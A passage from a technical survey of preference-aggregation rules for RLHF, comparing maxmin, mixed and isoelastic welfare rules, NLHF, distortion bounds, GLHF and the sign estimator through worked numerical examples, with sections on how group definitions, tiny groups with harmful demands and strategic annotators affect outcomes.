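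This minimum rule also differs from maxmin. An earlier paper by the same team, *A Systematic Evaluation of Preference Aggregation in Federated RLHF for Pluralistic Alignment* (Srewa, Zhao and Elmalaki, 2025), defines the minimum rule as the lowest group reward for each answer, whereas maxmin averages each group's reward over all answers and then takes the minimum. Suppose the best answer to one question gives two groups rewards of 1 and 0, the best answer to another gives them 0 and 1, and each question also has a compromise answer that gives both groups 0.4. The minimum rule chooses the compromises, so each group averages 0.4. Maxmin can choose the other two answers, which give each group an average of 0.5. The minimum rule protects people who ask only one kind of question, but it may lower every group's average reward.

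### Mixing the average with the worst case

Developers who find maxmin too severe can give the worst-off group extra weight without giving it complete priority. Ramesh and colleagues acknowledge that their own worst-group objective may be too conservative and harm average performance. In an appendix, they propose a mixture of the two. They apply it to DPO losses, but the same idea works for rewards:

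$$\max_{\pi}\;(1-\chi)\sum_k\mu_k\,u_k(\pi)+\chi\,\min_k u_k(\pi)$$

The weights $\mu_k$ add up to 1 and can count people equally or groups equally. With $\chi=0$ this is the average rule, and with $\chi=1$ it is maxmin. Every group keeps a weight of at least $(1-\chi)\mu_k$. With five equally weighted groups and $\chi=0.3$, for example, each group's weight stays between 0.14 and 0.44.

In the running example, suppose the developer weights people equally and $\beta$ is close to 0. Under the mixed rule, A is worth $0.8(1-\chi)$, B is worth $0.66-0.16\chi$, and the maxmin lottery between B and C is worth 0.583 for any $\chi$. The rule therefore selects A when $\chi$ is below 0.22, B when it is between 0.22 and 0.48, and the lottery when it is above 0.48. The policy changes abruptly at both thresholds, and raising $\chi$ from 0.5 to 1 has no effect.

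The mixed rule also largely avoids Harsanyi's problem of large sacrifices for tiny gains. In the earlier case, response X was worth 1 to the majority and 0.50 to the minority, and Y was worth 0.52 and 0.51. Maxmin chooses Y, but the mixed rule chooses X unless $\chi$ is above about 0.97.

### From the average to maxmin by degrees

Welfare economists have a smoother family of rules, called isoelastic:

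$$W_a=\sum_k\mu_k\,\frac{u_k^{1-a}}{1-a}\quad(a\neq1),\qquad W_1=\sum_k\mu_k\ln u_k$$

The parameter $a$ measures inequality aversion. The rule is the average rule when $a=0$ and the weighted Nash rule when $a=1$, and it approaches maxmin as $a$ grows. Xiong and Singh's rule, described earlier, belongs to the same family, with $p=1-a$.

Language-model researchers used this family before MaxMin-RLHF. Bakker and colleagues (2022), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Find Agreement Among Humans with Diverse Preferences*, trained a model to write statements that a group of people with different opinions could agree on. A reward model predicted how much each person would agree with a candidate statement, given that person's own opinion. A welfare function then combined these predictions to rank the candidates. They used the average rule in their main results because it was easier to interpret,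 and put results for the Nash and Rawlsian rules in an appendix. They assumed that predicted agreement was on the same scale for everyone.

People preferred the model's statements to the best opinions written by participants more than 65% of the time. When the researchers secretly left some group members out of the calculation, those members were more likely to disagree with the resulting statement. This shows that it matters whose preferences go into the welfare function, but not which function is best. The method also chose among statements for a small group whose members' opinions it already had. MaxMin-RLHF has a harder task because it trains one policy for people with much less information about them.

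The table applies both kinds of softer rule to the running example, with people weighted equally and $\beta$ close to 0.

| Rule | A | B | C | Majority's reward | Minority's reward | Average per person |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average ($a=0$), or $\chi$ below 0.22 | 100% | 0% | 0% | 1 | 0 | 0.80 |
| $a=0.5$ | 69% | 31% | 0% | 0.91 | 0.16 | 0.76 |
| Nash ($a=1$) | 33% | 67% | 0% | 0.80 | 0.33 | 0.71 |
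| $a=2$ | 7% | 93% | 0% | 0.72 | 0.47 | 0.67 |
| $a$ from 2.6 to 5.1, or $\chi$ from 0.22 to 0.48 | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.66 |
| $a=10$ | 0% | 92% | 8% | 0.64 | 0.54 | 0.62 |
| Maxmin, or $\chi$ above 0.48 | 0% | 83% | 17% | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.58 |

Under the Nash rule, the model answers A a third of the time and B two thirds of the time. Compared with the average rule, this raises the minority's reward from 0 to 0.33 and lowers the average by 0.09. Going from B to the maxmin lottery is a worse trade, because it raises the minority's reward by only 0.08 and lowers the average by about as much. If the developer weighted the two groups equally, the model would always answer B under the Nash rule.

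Another family, which Park and colleagues proposed in 2024, combines the $N$ groups' rewards for each answer:

$$\frac{1}{b}\log\left(\frac{1}{N}\sum_k e^{b\,r_k}\right)$$

This approaches the plain average as $b$ approaches 0 and the minimum as $b$ becomes very negative. Positive values of $b$ favour the group that does best. It scores each answer separately, so lotteries are unnecessary without a KL penalty. With people weighted equally in the running example, it selects A when $b$ is above about −1.4 and B when $b$ is below that.

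APPA adapts this formula by replacing the single $b$ with the groups' changing weights, which are always positive. When the weights are equal, the formula gives a slightly higher combined reward to an answer whose rewards are unequal across groups. For two groups with weights of 0.5, rewards of 1 and 0 combine to 0.281, while rewards of 0.5 and 0.5 combine to only 0.25. APPA relies on the weights to correct the imbalance over time. With many groups, each weight is small and the effect is negligible.

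Softer rules still depend on how the developer scales the rewards. If we add 0.6 to all the minority's rewards in the running example, its members' choices stay the same, but under the Nash rule the model now answers A every time, and the minority's reward is 0 on the original scale. Under the mixed rule with $\chi=0.3$, the model goes from always answering B to answering A half the time, so the minority's reward falls from 0.50 to 0.25. Isoelastic rules are particularly sensitive to the zero point. When $a$ is 1 or more, they give very high priority to a group whose reward is close to 0, even if the zero is arbitrary.

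### Choosing how much priority to give

Ramesh and colleagues leave the choice of $\chi$ to future work. Its value is hard to choose directly because the same $\chi$ can have no effect on the policy for one set of groups and greatly change it for another.

It is easier to ask people about inequality aversion. Suppose the majority's reward is twice the minority's. A small gain for a minority member then counts twice as much as the same gain for a majority member with $a=1$, four times as much with $a=2$, and 32 times as much with $a=5$. A developer could ask users, or whoever oversees the system, how large a loss to better-served people they would accept for a given gain to worse-served ones. Their answers imply a value of $a$ if the rewards have a meaningful zero.

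A developer could also decide how much average reward to give up, then help the worst-off group as much as possible within that limit. With a 10% limit in the running example, the average can't fall below 0.72. The best policy then answers A 43% of the time and B the rest, which gives the majority 0.83 and the minority 0.29. A 20% limit allows a policy that answers B 96% of the time and C 4%, which gives the majority 0.67 and the minority 0.52. This approach is probably the easiest to explain to users, and it can produce compromises between A and B that the mixed rule skips.

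To set a sensible limit, a developer needs some idea of the whole trade-off, but training a separate policy for every possible compromise takes a lot of compute. Tsoi and Dönmez tested two shortcuts on helpfulness and harmlessness. Both start with models trained at a few weightings of the two goals. The developer can then use the model nearest to the desired weighting, or blend the parameters of the models on either side of it. Both shortcuts can cover the range between the trained models, but neither consistently matched a model trained at the desired weighting. They could help a developer narrow down the options before training the final policy directly.

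## Maxmin compared with majority and average-utility rules

Maxmin and its softer versions need a reward function for each group, so a developer with only anonymous comparisons has to use a rule based on the share of people who prefer one response to another.

### Three kinds of majority rule

Pooled RLHF, the most common of these rules, ranks responses roughly by Borda count. Many developers first replace the annotators' judgments on each pair of responses with the majority's choice. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) point out in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* that this changes the voting rule to Copeland's, which ranks responses by how many others they beat in a majority vote.

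Nash learning from human feedback (NLHF) does without rewards. Let $P(\pi\succ\pi')$ be the probability that a random person prefers a response from policy $\pi$ to one from policy $\pi'$. NLHF looks for

$$\max_{\pi}\min_{\pi'}P(\pi\succ\pi')$$

A policy beats itself exactly half the time, so no policy can guarantee a win rate above 1/2. The solution guarantees 1/2, so no other policy beats it in a population-wide comparison. Developers approximate it by training a policy against earlier versions of itself.

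If one response beats every other by majority vote, NLHF without a KL penalty gives that response every time. Sometimes no such response exists. Suppose 40% of people rank A over B over C, 35% rank B over C over A, and 25% rank C over A over B. Then A beats B with 65% of the vote, B beats C with 75%, and C beats A with 60%. In this case NLHF gives A half the time, B 20% of the time and C 30% of the time. Each response wins exactly half its comparisons against this mixture, which social choice theorists call a maximal lottery.

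The NLHF formula looks like maxmin, but it takes the minimum over rival policies instead of groups, so it doesn't protect minorities. In the running example, 80% of people prefer A to either alternative, so NLHF always answers A and the minority gets nothing. NLHF can also favour the majority more than pooled training does. In the earlier example where pooled training ranked Y first although 60% of people preferred X, NLHF would always choose X, which is worth 0 to the other 40%.

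### Why strength of preference gets lost

Pooled training and NLHF both use only the share of people who prefer each response in a pair. A developer with one choice per annotator can't always tell which response has the higher average utility. Halpern and colleagues point out that such a developer also can't tell whether there is any inequality for maxmin or the Nash rule to correct, because an even split can come from general indifference or from strong, opposed preferences.

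Halpern and colleagues report that two comparisons per annotator are enough to identify the mix of preferences in a population, under mild conditions on how those preferences are structured. A developer could then optimise any welfare rule, including maxmin. The time people take to choose may also indicate how strongly they feel. But existing datasets often contain few comparisons per person. *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?* cites a dataset of 240,000 votes from 90,000 users, an average of fewer than three each.

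Anonymous choices carry some information about how strongly people prefer an option, because people choose less consistently when they care less. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the probability that a person chooses the option they prefer rises almost linearly with the difference in utility while that difference is small, then flattens.

### How much average utility a rule can lose

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, calculated how much this flattening can reduce average utility. They assume that everyone's utilities lie between 0 and 1, and that a person chooses $y$ over $y'$ with probability $\sigma(s[U(y)-U(y')])$, where $s$ is the consistency of choices described earlier and is the same for everyone. A method's distortion is the best achievable average utility divided by the average utility of the policy it learns, in the worst case over all populations.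 A distortion of 2 means that the policy could get as little as half the best achievable average utility.

With unlimited data, the distortion of NLHF is exactly

$$D(s)=\frac{s}{2}\cdot\frac{1+e^{-s}}{1-e^{-s}}$$

which is close to $s/2$ when $s$ is large. Pooled RLHF does worse. Without a KL limit its distortion is greater than $D(s)$, grows at least as fast as $s$, and is at most $D(s)^2$. DPO has the same distortion as RLHF in this analysis.

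| $s$ | How often people pick a response worth 1 over one worth 0 | NLHF distortion | Share of the best average that NLHF guarantees | Upper bound for pooled RLHF, no KL limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 1.08 | 92% | 1.17 |
| 2 | 88% | 1.31 | 76% | 1.72 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 2.53 | 39% | 6.42 |
| 10 | over 99.99% | 5.00 | 20% | 25.0 |

The proof for NLHF is short. The choice curve is steepest at zero, where its slope is $s/4$. A straight line from the middle of the curve to the point where the utility difference is 1 has the smaller slope $\sigma(s)-\tfrac12$. These two slopes limit how far votes can depart from utilities. If $\bar U(\pi)$ is the average utility of a policy, then

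$$P(\pi\succ\pi')-\tfrac12\;\le\;\tfrac{s}{4}\,\bar U(\pi)-\big(\sigma(s)-\tfrac12\big)\,\bar U(\pi')$$

No policy beats the NLHF policy, so the left side is at least 0 when $\pi$ is the NLHF policy and $\pi'$ is the policy with the highest average utility. Because $D(s)$ is the ratio of the two slopes, rearranging shows that the highest average utility is at most $D(s)$ times the NLHF policy's average utility.

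No rule can guarantee a lower distortion than $D(s)$ from one comparison per person when there are many possible responses. For example, with $s=5$ and 100 responses, a fifth of the population might value one special response at 1 and the rest at 0, while everyone else values the special response at 0 and the others at 0.1. Every comparison then splits almost exactly 50:50, so the developer can't identify the special response, even though its average utility is 0.20 and the others' is 0.08.

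Group labels would solve this, because the minority picks the special response 99% of the time. But the maxmin policy would then give the special response only one time in eleven, for a utility of 0.09 in both groups. The average rule would give it every time, and the majority's utility would be zero.

Large values of $s$ are plausible if the possible responses include very bad ones. Nearly everyone would choose a good answer over gibberish, so $s$ would be at least 5 on a scale running from gibberish to a good answer. The guarantees are weak when $s$ is this large, but they describe the worst case, and a typical population could lose far less.

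### Does RLHF fail exponentially?

Pooled RLHF looks much worse when Gölz and colleagues require the policy to stay close to the reference model. Its distortion can then grow exponentially with $s$, and it has no limit if the developer can choose response pairs in any way instead of drawing the two responses independently. NLHF's distortion stays at $D(s)$ in both cases, measured against the best policy that is equally close to the reference model.

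The construction has three responses, D, E and F, with $s=10$. Nearly everyone values F at 1, D at 0.1 and E at 0, but one person in 5,000 values E at 1 and both D and F at 0. F wins nearly every comparison with D or E, but E beats F in about 2.5 of every 10,000 comparisons, while D beats F in about 2.2. If F is about 25,000 times as common in the data as D or E, the comparisons with F determine the fitted rewards, and E scores higher than D.

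This does no harm if the policy can answer F, but it matters when the reference model almost never produces F and the KL limit leaves only a choice between D and E. RLHF then picks E, whose average utility is 0.0002, instead of D, whose average is 0.1. NLHF picks D because it uses the direct comparison between the two, which D wins 73% of the time.

The result therefore depends on a sharp mismatch between the responses annotators compared and those the reference model produces. Gölz and colleagues didn't determine what happens without one. Oko, Ulichney and colleagues, again including Haghtalab, address that question in *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited* (2026). They limit the mismatch by assuming that the logarithm of the ratio between a response's frequency in the data and in the reference model's output is at most $B$. They also clip the learned rewards so that extreme scores can't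 dominate.

Under these assumptions, and with a KL penalty in what they call a representative range, the distortion of RLHF grows roughly in proportion to $sB$. If a response can be up to a thousand times as common in the data as in the reference model's output, $B$ is about 6.9. With no mismatch between the two, the distortion is of order $s$, which is the best possible apart from a constant factor. A developer should be close to this case if its annotators compare fresh answers from the reference model, but may not be if it reuses a public dataset of other models' answers.

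The two papers are compatible, and together they suggest that disagreement among users doesn't by itself make RLHF disastrous on average. But neither result protects a minority, because always answering A in the running example has a distortion of 1, the best possible value.

By contrast, maxmin without a KL penalty chooses a response worth a tiny amount to both groups over one worth 1 to the majority and 0 to the minority, so its distortion has no upper limit in general. There is a limit if each of $K$ groups has some response worth 1 to it. A policy that gives each group's favourite response $1/K$ of the time provides every group with at least $1/K$, so the average utility under maxmin must also be at least $1/K$.

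### When a reward model contradicts everyone

If every annotator prefers one response to another, the reward model should give the first a higher score. Economists call this requirement unanimity, or Pareto efficiency, and every standard voting rule satisfies it. Halpern and colleagues review a theorem by Ge and colleagues showing that pooled training can violate unanimity when the reward is a weighted sum of fixed features. This is a more basic failure than neglecting a minority. The theorem covers the Bradley-Terry loss and a broad family of similar losses, and Hollender and Kraiczy later extended it to richer reward models.

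A small invented example shows how this can happen. Responses differ in jargon and politeness.

| Response | Jargon | Politeness |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.1 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 5 | 0 |

Suppose 40% of annotators like jargon and 60% dislike it, while everyone values politeness half as much as the first group values jargon. Assume also that annotators always choose the response they prefer. Everyone prefers response 2 to response 1 because response 2 is slightly more polite. The first group ranks the responses 4, 3, 2, 1, and the second ranks them 2, 1, 3, 4.

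Fitting a single linear reward to every pair gives jargon a weight of about −0.10 and politeness about −0.13, so response 1 scores higher than response 2. Response 4 has five times as much jargon as response 3, but both lose to response 1 by 60 to 40. The weight on jargon therefore has to be small, and the best fit accounts for the rest of response 3's losses with a negative weight on politeness. The unanimous comparison has little effect because responses 1 and 2 differ by only 0.1.

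Training a separate reward model for each group avoids the mistake here, because a linear reward can fit each group's choices perfectly. Both models score response 2 above response 1, and so does any weighted sum of them, including the one maxmin uses. NLHF would choose response 2, which beats every alternative.

Halpern and colleagues also describe how adding near-copies of a response to the data, such as paraphrases, can change the rewards that pooled training gives to unrelated responses. Procaccia and colleagues propose giving less weight to responses that have many close neighbours, but the developer then has to decide what counts as close. Exact copies don't affect NLHF, though near-copies can.

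### Can a developer recover average utility?

Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, argue that average reward is the natural target for a policy that everyone shares. They prove that, under weak conditions, only a weighted sum of the groups' rewards, possibly plus a constant, ranks responses the same way for every set of rewards consistent with people's choices. This rules out maxmin and the Nash rule, for much the same reason that adding 0.6 to the minority's rewards changed the maxmin policy in the earlier example. A developer can still use maxmin by fixing a common zero point, but has to justify that choice on other grounds.

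One of their examples concerns summaries of different lengths, with three equally common types of user.

| | Short | Medium | Long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type 1 | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| Type 2 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Type 3 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Average | 1.33 | 1 | 1.33 |

The average rule ranks short and long summaries above medium ones, but DPO on pooled data ranks medium first. Shirali and colleagues consider this a drawback and call it "mediocrity promotion". NLHF would also choose medium, because it narrowly beats each alternative, and so would maxmin, because type 3 gets nothing from short or long summaries. Whether the medium summary is mediocre or a fair compromise depends on whether type 3's small gain should count for more than the larger gains of types 1 and 2.

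The average-utility rule is hard to apply because pooling people's judgments averages their choice probabilities rather than their rewards. To a first approximation, the resulting error depends on how much rewards vary between people. Two judgments by the same person give some information about that variation, and Shirali and colleagues use such pairs to correct the DPO loss approximately.

They also consider a case where one person of every type judges each pair. Suppose two types have reward gaps $\Delta_1$ and $\Delta_2$ in favour of A. The odds that both choose A, compared with both choosing B, are

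$$\frac{\sigma(\Delta_1)\,\sigma(\Delta_2)}{\sigma(-\Delta_1)\,\sigma(-\Delta_2)}=e^{\Delta_1+\Delta_2}$$

The pairs on which everyone agrees therefore give the sum of the rewards, and so the average. This method is exact, but it discards every pair on which the types disagree. If two types choose A with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, they agree only 18% of the time. Five types choosing at random all agree about 6% of the time. Shirali and colleagues prove that no loss of this direct kind can use the remaining data and still find the right policy. The alternative is to train a reward model for each type and average them, which takes more computation and storage.

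In *The Sign Estimator*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2025) try to recover people's average preferences from anonymous choices. They show that pooled training produces a weighted average when rewards are linear and differences between responses are normally distributed. This average gives the least weight to those who choose most consistently, so people who feel strongly count for less.

The proposed remedy replaces the usual loss with one that counts only whether the reward model scores the chosen response higher, and ignores by how much. With enough data, the best reward model then ranks every pair as the majority does, if a reward function can do so. The majority prefers the response with the higher average utility if people's departures from the average are symmetric, meaning that a departure in one direction is as likely as an equal departure in the other. Under that assumption, the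 method recovers the order of responses by average utility, but recovering the size of the gaps between them requires further assumptions. For linear rewards, the method's error shrinks with the cube root of the number of comparisons, so halving it takes about eight times as much data.

In simulations with artificial users based on real people, the sign estimator disagreed with the population's average preference on 8% of comparisons, compared with 12% for standard RLHF. It also reduced the angle between the estimated and true preference weights from 63° to 41°. These results are encouraging because the simulations didn't assume symmetry.

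The sign estimator still follows the majority when its symmetry assumption fails badly. Aouad and colleagues motivate their work with a population in which 70% slightly prefer one option, by 1, and 30% strongly prefer the other, by 3 or more. Pooled training picks the majority's option although its average utility is lower. The sign estimator makes the same choice because that option still wins just over half the votes. The symmetry assumption excludes small groups with strong preferences, which are the case maxmin is meant for.

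A developer who does have separate rewards can compromise between the average and maxmin. Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026) show in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* how to maximise average welfare while limiting the harm to any person or group. They assume linear utilities and describe each policy by a vector of its average effects on the features people care about. Each person's welfare is then a weighted sum of those effects, so a limit on harm is a linear constraint. Tightening the limit as far as possible for the worst-off person gives maxmin.

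### A guarantee for every group

All of these rules produce one policy that treats everyone alike. Brodkey and colleagues remove that restriction in Groupwise Learning from Human Feedback (GLHF) by using information about the person asking. In the running example, a policy that distinguished the two groups could give everyone their favourite response.

With separate groups, a developer could simply run NLHF once for each. But someone can be a woman, a parent and over 60, and can receive only one answer. Training a policy for every combination doesn't scale, because 20 overlapping groups can have about a million combinations. GLHF instead keeps one component policy per group and repeats these steps:

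1. Draw a user and mix the component policies of all the groups they belong to, using a weight for each group.
2. Ask the user to compare two responses. In the active version of the method, one of them comes from the current mixture.
3. Update the component policies of that user's groups towards the response that won.
4. Raise a group's weight if its component policy did better than the mixture, and lower it if it did worse.

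The final policy averages the mixtures from all rounds. Brodkey and colleagues prove that, with enough data, every group $k$ gets at least

$$\frac{1}{D(s)}\times\text{(its highest average utility under any one fixed policy)}$$

This is the NLHF guarantee applied to all the groups at once. The statistical error shrinks with the square root of the number of comparisons from the group and grows slowly with the number of groups. If all members of a group share a favourite response and the KL limit allows the policy to give it every time, the group's distortion approaches 1 for any value of $s$.

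The guarantee differs from maxmin because it compares each group's outcome with what that group could have had. Like a regret rule, it counts a group as well served if no fixed policy could do much for it. It also uses NLHF's majority comparisons inside each group, so it protects a minority within a group only if the developer lists that minority as a group too.

Brodkey and colleagues tested GLHF on 3,369 people's ratings of four coffees. They turned each person's ratings into a single comparison for training, then measured utility on the ratings of people they had left out. The six overlapping groups were the whole population and groups defined by age, coffee expertise, gender, having children and working from home. In another test, the language model Claude Haiku 4.5 played sixteen personas and rated six answers to "Why is the sky blue?" as each one. The table shows the average distortion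 of the worst-served group.

| Policy | Coffee ratings | Simulated ratings of answers |
|---|---|---|
| GLHF with groups | 1.08 | 1.07 |
| GLHF without groups | 1.25 | 1.35 |
| NLHF | 1.28 | 1.36 |
| Equal chance of every option | 1.12 | 1.74 |

A distortion of 1.08 means that the worst-served group got about 93% of what its best fixed policy would have given it, compared with about 78% at 1.28. The same algorithm without the groups does little better than NLHF, so most of the improvement comes from using them. On the coffee data, NLHF did better than random selection for the population as a whole but worse for several subgroups, so its worst-served group was worse off than under random selection.

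In this test, simulated drinkers always chose the coffee they had rated higher, so $s$ was infinite and the theory gave no guarantee. With $s=4$, the coffee figures were similar, at 1.09 for GLHF and 1.27 for NLHF. But Brodkey and colleagues chose the coffee groups by judgment after looking at part of the data, and they included groups whose tastes differed from the average. That may make GLHF's advantage larger than it would be for groups chosen without looking at the data. They also didn't compare GLHF with a maxmin policy, so the test doesn't show how GLHF compares with a method designed for the worst-off.

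### The rules side by side

The guarantees below assume plenty of data. Those that involve $s$ also assume Bradley-Terry choices and utilities between 0 and 1.

| Rule | Information needed | Guarantee for the average | Guarantee for the worst-off | Known failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled RLHF | Anonymous comparisons | Distortion at most $D(s)^2$ without a KL limit; of order $s$ with clipped rewards and matching data | None | Can contradict a unanimous preference; depends on which responses annotators compared |
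| NLHF | Anonymous comparisons | Distortion at most $D(s)$, with or without a KL limit | None | Can give a minority nothing; ignores strong preferences once choices are consistent |
| Average utility | Reward differences on a common scale, from repeated judgments or separate reward models | Highest possible | None | Can give a minority nothing; anonymous data can't identify the average in general |
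| Maxmin | Group labels or several choices per person, and reward levels on a common scale | None in general; at least $1/K$ if each of $K$ groups has a response worth 1 and there is no KL penalty | Highest possible minimum | Can impose large losses for tiny gains; depends on arbitrary zero points |
| GLHF | One comparison per person, plus group membership in training and use | Distortion at most $D(s)$ if the whole population is one of the groups | Distortion at most $D(s)$ for every listed group, relative to its own best fixed policy | Doesn't protect unlisted groups; can't tell users apart if their groups are unknown |

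## Which groups count, and whether annotators answer truthfully

Maxmin protects only the groups that a developer measures. Splitting a group into two halves with identical preferences leaves the policy unchanged. But members of a real group usually differ, so how the developer divides people can determine which answer they get.

### How the division changes the answer

In the running example, the minority's rewards for A, B and C are 0, 0.5 and 1. Suppose these are averages over two equal halves, one that finds B almost as good as C and one that finds B nearly useless. The last two columns show each person's expected reward under maxmin with $\beta$ close to 0.

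| | A | B | C | Minority treated as one group | Halves treated as separate groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority (80%) | 1 | 0.7 | 0 | 0.58 | 0.50 |
| First half of the minority (10%) | 0 | 0.9 | 1 | 0.92 | 0.50 |
| Second half of the minority (10%) | 0 | 0.1 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.50 |

If the developer treats the minority as one group, the policy gives B five times in six and C once in six, as before. If the developer separates the halves, the policy gives A and C half the time each and never gives B. The second half of the minority gains 0.25, and the average per person falls from 0.58 to 0.50.

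A group's reward is the average of its subgroups' rewards, so the worst-off subgroup can't do better than the group as a whole. Splitting groups further can therefore lower but never raise the best achievable minimum group reward. When a developer reports a high reward for the worst-off group, it may be high only because the groups were broad.

Maxmin can also choose different responses under two divisions with the same number of groups. Suppose half of all users live in cities and half in the countryside, with the same split among young and old. Response X is worth 1 to city users and 0 to rural users, and response Y is worth 0.4 to everyone. If the developer groups people by age, X gives each group an average of 0.5, so maxmin always chooses X, even though half of each group gets nothing from it. If the developer groups people by where they live, maxmin always chooses Y.

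Brodkey and colleagues use a quantity that can reveal this problem. It is the average reward if every member of a group got their own favourite response, minus the highest average that one shared policy could give them. This is 0.2 for the age groups (0.7 minus 0.5) and zero for the groups based on residence. But it would also be zero if each person were a separate group, so a developer can't use it to decide when to stop dividing people into smaller groups.

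Finer groups also have less data. Wu and Bodhwani point out that an estimate for one combination of age, gender and religion may be based on far fewer people than an estimate for one gender. This is a particular problem for maxmin because it acts on the lowest estimate. If 100 groups are equally well off and each estimate has a standard error of 0.1, the lowest estimate will typically be about 0.25 below the true value, and maxmin would favour that group only because of sampling error.

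### Demographic groups and inferred groups

Demographic groups are easier to check than groups inferred from annotators' choices. A developer can recruit more members of a small group, and outsiders can later test how well the model serves them. Wu and Bodhwani think demographic labels are most useful for this kind of auditing, and warn against assuming that a group has one viewpoint. But public preference datasets rarely include detailed demographics, as *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF* (2026) notes. The PRISM dataset, with ratings from 1,500 people in 75 countries, is an exception.

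There is little direct evidence on how well demographics predict which responses people prefer. *Demographic Prompting at Scale* (2026) cites earlier work in which individual annotators often differed more than demographic groups did, but those annotators were labeling text rather than choosing between responses.

Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM-X*, invited 530 PRISM participants back after two years to compare four models blind. One model received a description of the participant in its prompt. Some descriptions covered only demographics such as age, gender and employment, while others also summarised the participant's earlier preferences. The two kinds worked about equally well. The summaries may have added little to demographics, or the model may have made poor use of both, since participants preferred two fine-tuned models to the prompted one. One fine-tuned model had learned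 from everyone's pooled ratings, and the other, which also adapted to each participant's own ratings, was only slightly more popular.

Inferring groups from choices requires stable differences between people, and these have also been hard to find. Eldagla, Rane and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity*, split each person's reward function into a shared part and a personal part, then tested whether the personal part helped predict choices kept out of training. For 200 people from Community Alignment, the five-country dataset by Zhang, Milli and colleagues, the personal part changed accuracy by less than 0.1 percentage points, although the typical person had made 225 comparisons. It gave no reliable benefit on PRISM either.

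The method does work when the differences are large. On artificial data with built-in disagreements, accuracy was 40 points higher when people's choices were predicted from their own reward function rather than someone else's. Eldagla and colleagues don't rule out weaker preferences, or preferences that their method can't represent. PRISM may also understate disagreement, because its models were told to keep answers under 50 words, and length was the most common source of disagreement in MultiPref.

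A developer who infers groups can run a similar test by checking whether each group's reward model predicts that group's new choices better than another group's model does. If it doesn't, the groups are probably noise. Carelessness can also look like a shared preference. Ghafouri and colleagues found that the most inconsistent annotators rated content as less harmful than the most consistent ones did. A clustering algorithm could therefore put the inconsistent annotators in a group that appears to tolerate harmful answers.

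Each approach leaves some people out. Grouping people by demographics hides members who disagree with the rest of their group and misses people whose relevant trait nobody recorded. PRISM's participants are disproportionately White, Western and English-speaking, so groups based on its data would represent many other people poorly. Inferring groups from feedback leaves out anyone who gave none, which is usually most users. If a developer looks for two groups when there are three, the method may merge the smallest with a larger one, possibly without its members ever finding out.

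### Very small groups and harmful demands

Protecting a few people can greatly reduce average welfare. Wojtowicz and colleagues estimated the preferences of 2,387 Community Alignment annotators and calculated the best average welfare that a policy could achieve without letting anyone's welfare fall below a set level. The reduction in average welfare came from protecting a small number of people. Given the results of Eldagla and colleagues, some of those people's unusual preferences may be estimation errors.

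The problem is worse if the small group wants something harmful. Suppose 1% of people want response H, such as instructions for making a weapon. They value H at 1 and A, B and C at 0, while everyone else in the original running example values H at −1. With $\beta$ close to 0, the maxmin policy gives H 23% of the time. The result would be the same if only one person in a million wanted H, provided the developer counted that person as a group.

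A KL penalty reduces the harm, but it has the odd side effect that the policy can ignore the preferences of everyone except the worst-off group. Suppose the reference model gives H once in a million answers and otherwise gives A, B and C equally often. With $\beta=0.1$, the maxmin policy gives H about 2% of the time. The people who want H are still the worst off, so they get all the weight. The rest of the time, the policy still gives A, B and C equally often, because nobody else's preferences affect it.

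One reply is to set a minimum group size, such as 5% of users, and merge smaller groups into larger ones. This is easy to justify when small samples make the estimates unreliable, but it makes protection depend on group size, which maxmin is meant to avoid. A 5% minimum would remove protection from a 4% group with a reasonable need, such as people who use screen readers, but preserve the influence of a 6% group with harmful demands.

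A developer could instead decide that some preferences don't count. Harsanyi wanted to exclude antisocial preferences such as sadism and envy from the average rule. Excluding them deals with harmful groups of any size, but the developer then has to judge people's reasons, which their choices don't reveal. Someone who prefers detailed answers about toxic chemicals may be a poisoner or a safety inspector. The method also stops being neutral between groups, and a developer could use it to ignore a minority that is merely unpopular.

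Fixed constraints rule out certain responses no matter who wants them, so the developer doesn't have to judge people. But if the developer bans H, the people who want it get 0 from every allowed policy, so the minimum is always 0 and maxmin scores all allowed policies equally. With a KL penalty, maxmin returns the reference model with H removed. The developer therefore also has to remove that group from the calculation, use leximin, or compare each group's regret over the allowed policies. Each of these restores the original mixture of B and C.

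Using constraints means that someone must settle the most serious questions before aggregation begins. Wojtowicz and colleagues acknowledge that limits on harm give power to whoever sets them. They add that ordinary RLHF already involves a similar choice, because the developer decides who the annotators are.

Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond RLHF and NLHF*, propose tying a group's influence to its size. For each response $y$, they find its worst result against any rival, and then set the policy in proportion to these results:

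$$\pi(y)=\frac{v(y)}{\sum_{z}v(z)},\qquad v(y)=\min_{y'\neq y}P(y\succ y')$$

If people in the running example always choose what they prefer, the worst results for A, B and C are 80%, 20% and 20%, so the policy gives A 67% of the time and the other two 17% each. If 1% of people wanted H and everyone else ranked it last, the policy would give H at most 1% of the time, though the developer would have to ban H to rule it out entirely. The rule needs no group labels, but it protects the minority much less than maxmin does, with an expected reward of 0.25 instead of 0.58.

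### Gaining by appearing worse off

So far the annotators have been honest. But maxmin favours whichever group seems worst off, which gives people a reason to exaggerate their dissatisfaction.

In the running example, suppose the minority's members answer as if B were worth 0.35 to them when it is really worth 0.5. B then appears to serve them worse than it does, so the policy gives B 74% of the time instead of 83%, and C the rest of the time. The minority's true expected reward rises from 0.58 to 0.63, and the majority's falls to 0.52.

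The lie would be hard to detect because minority members only have to choose C over B 66% of the time instead of 62%, and B over A 59% of the time instead of 62%. But they could easily exaggerate too much. If they answer as if B were worth 0.2, the policy drops B and splits its answers between A and C, which leaves the minority with 0.50. To lie successfully, they need a fair idea of what the majority wants.

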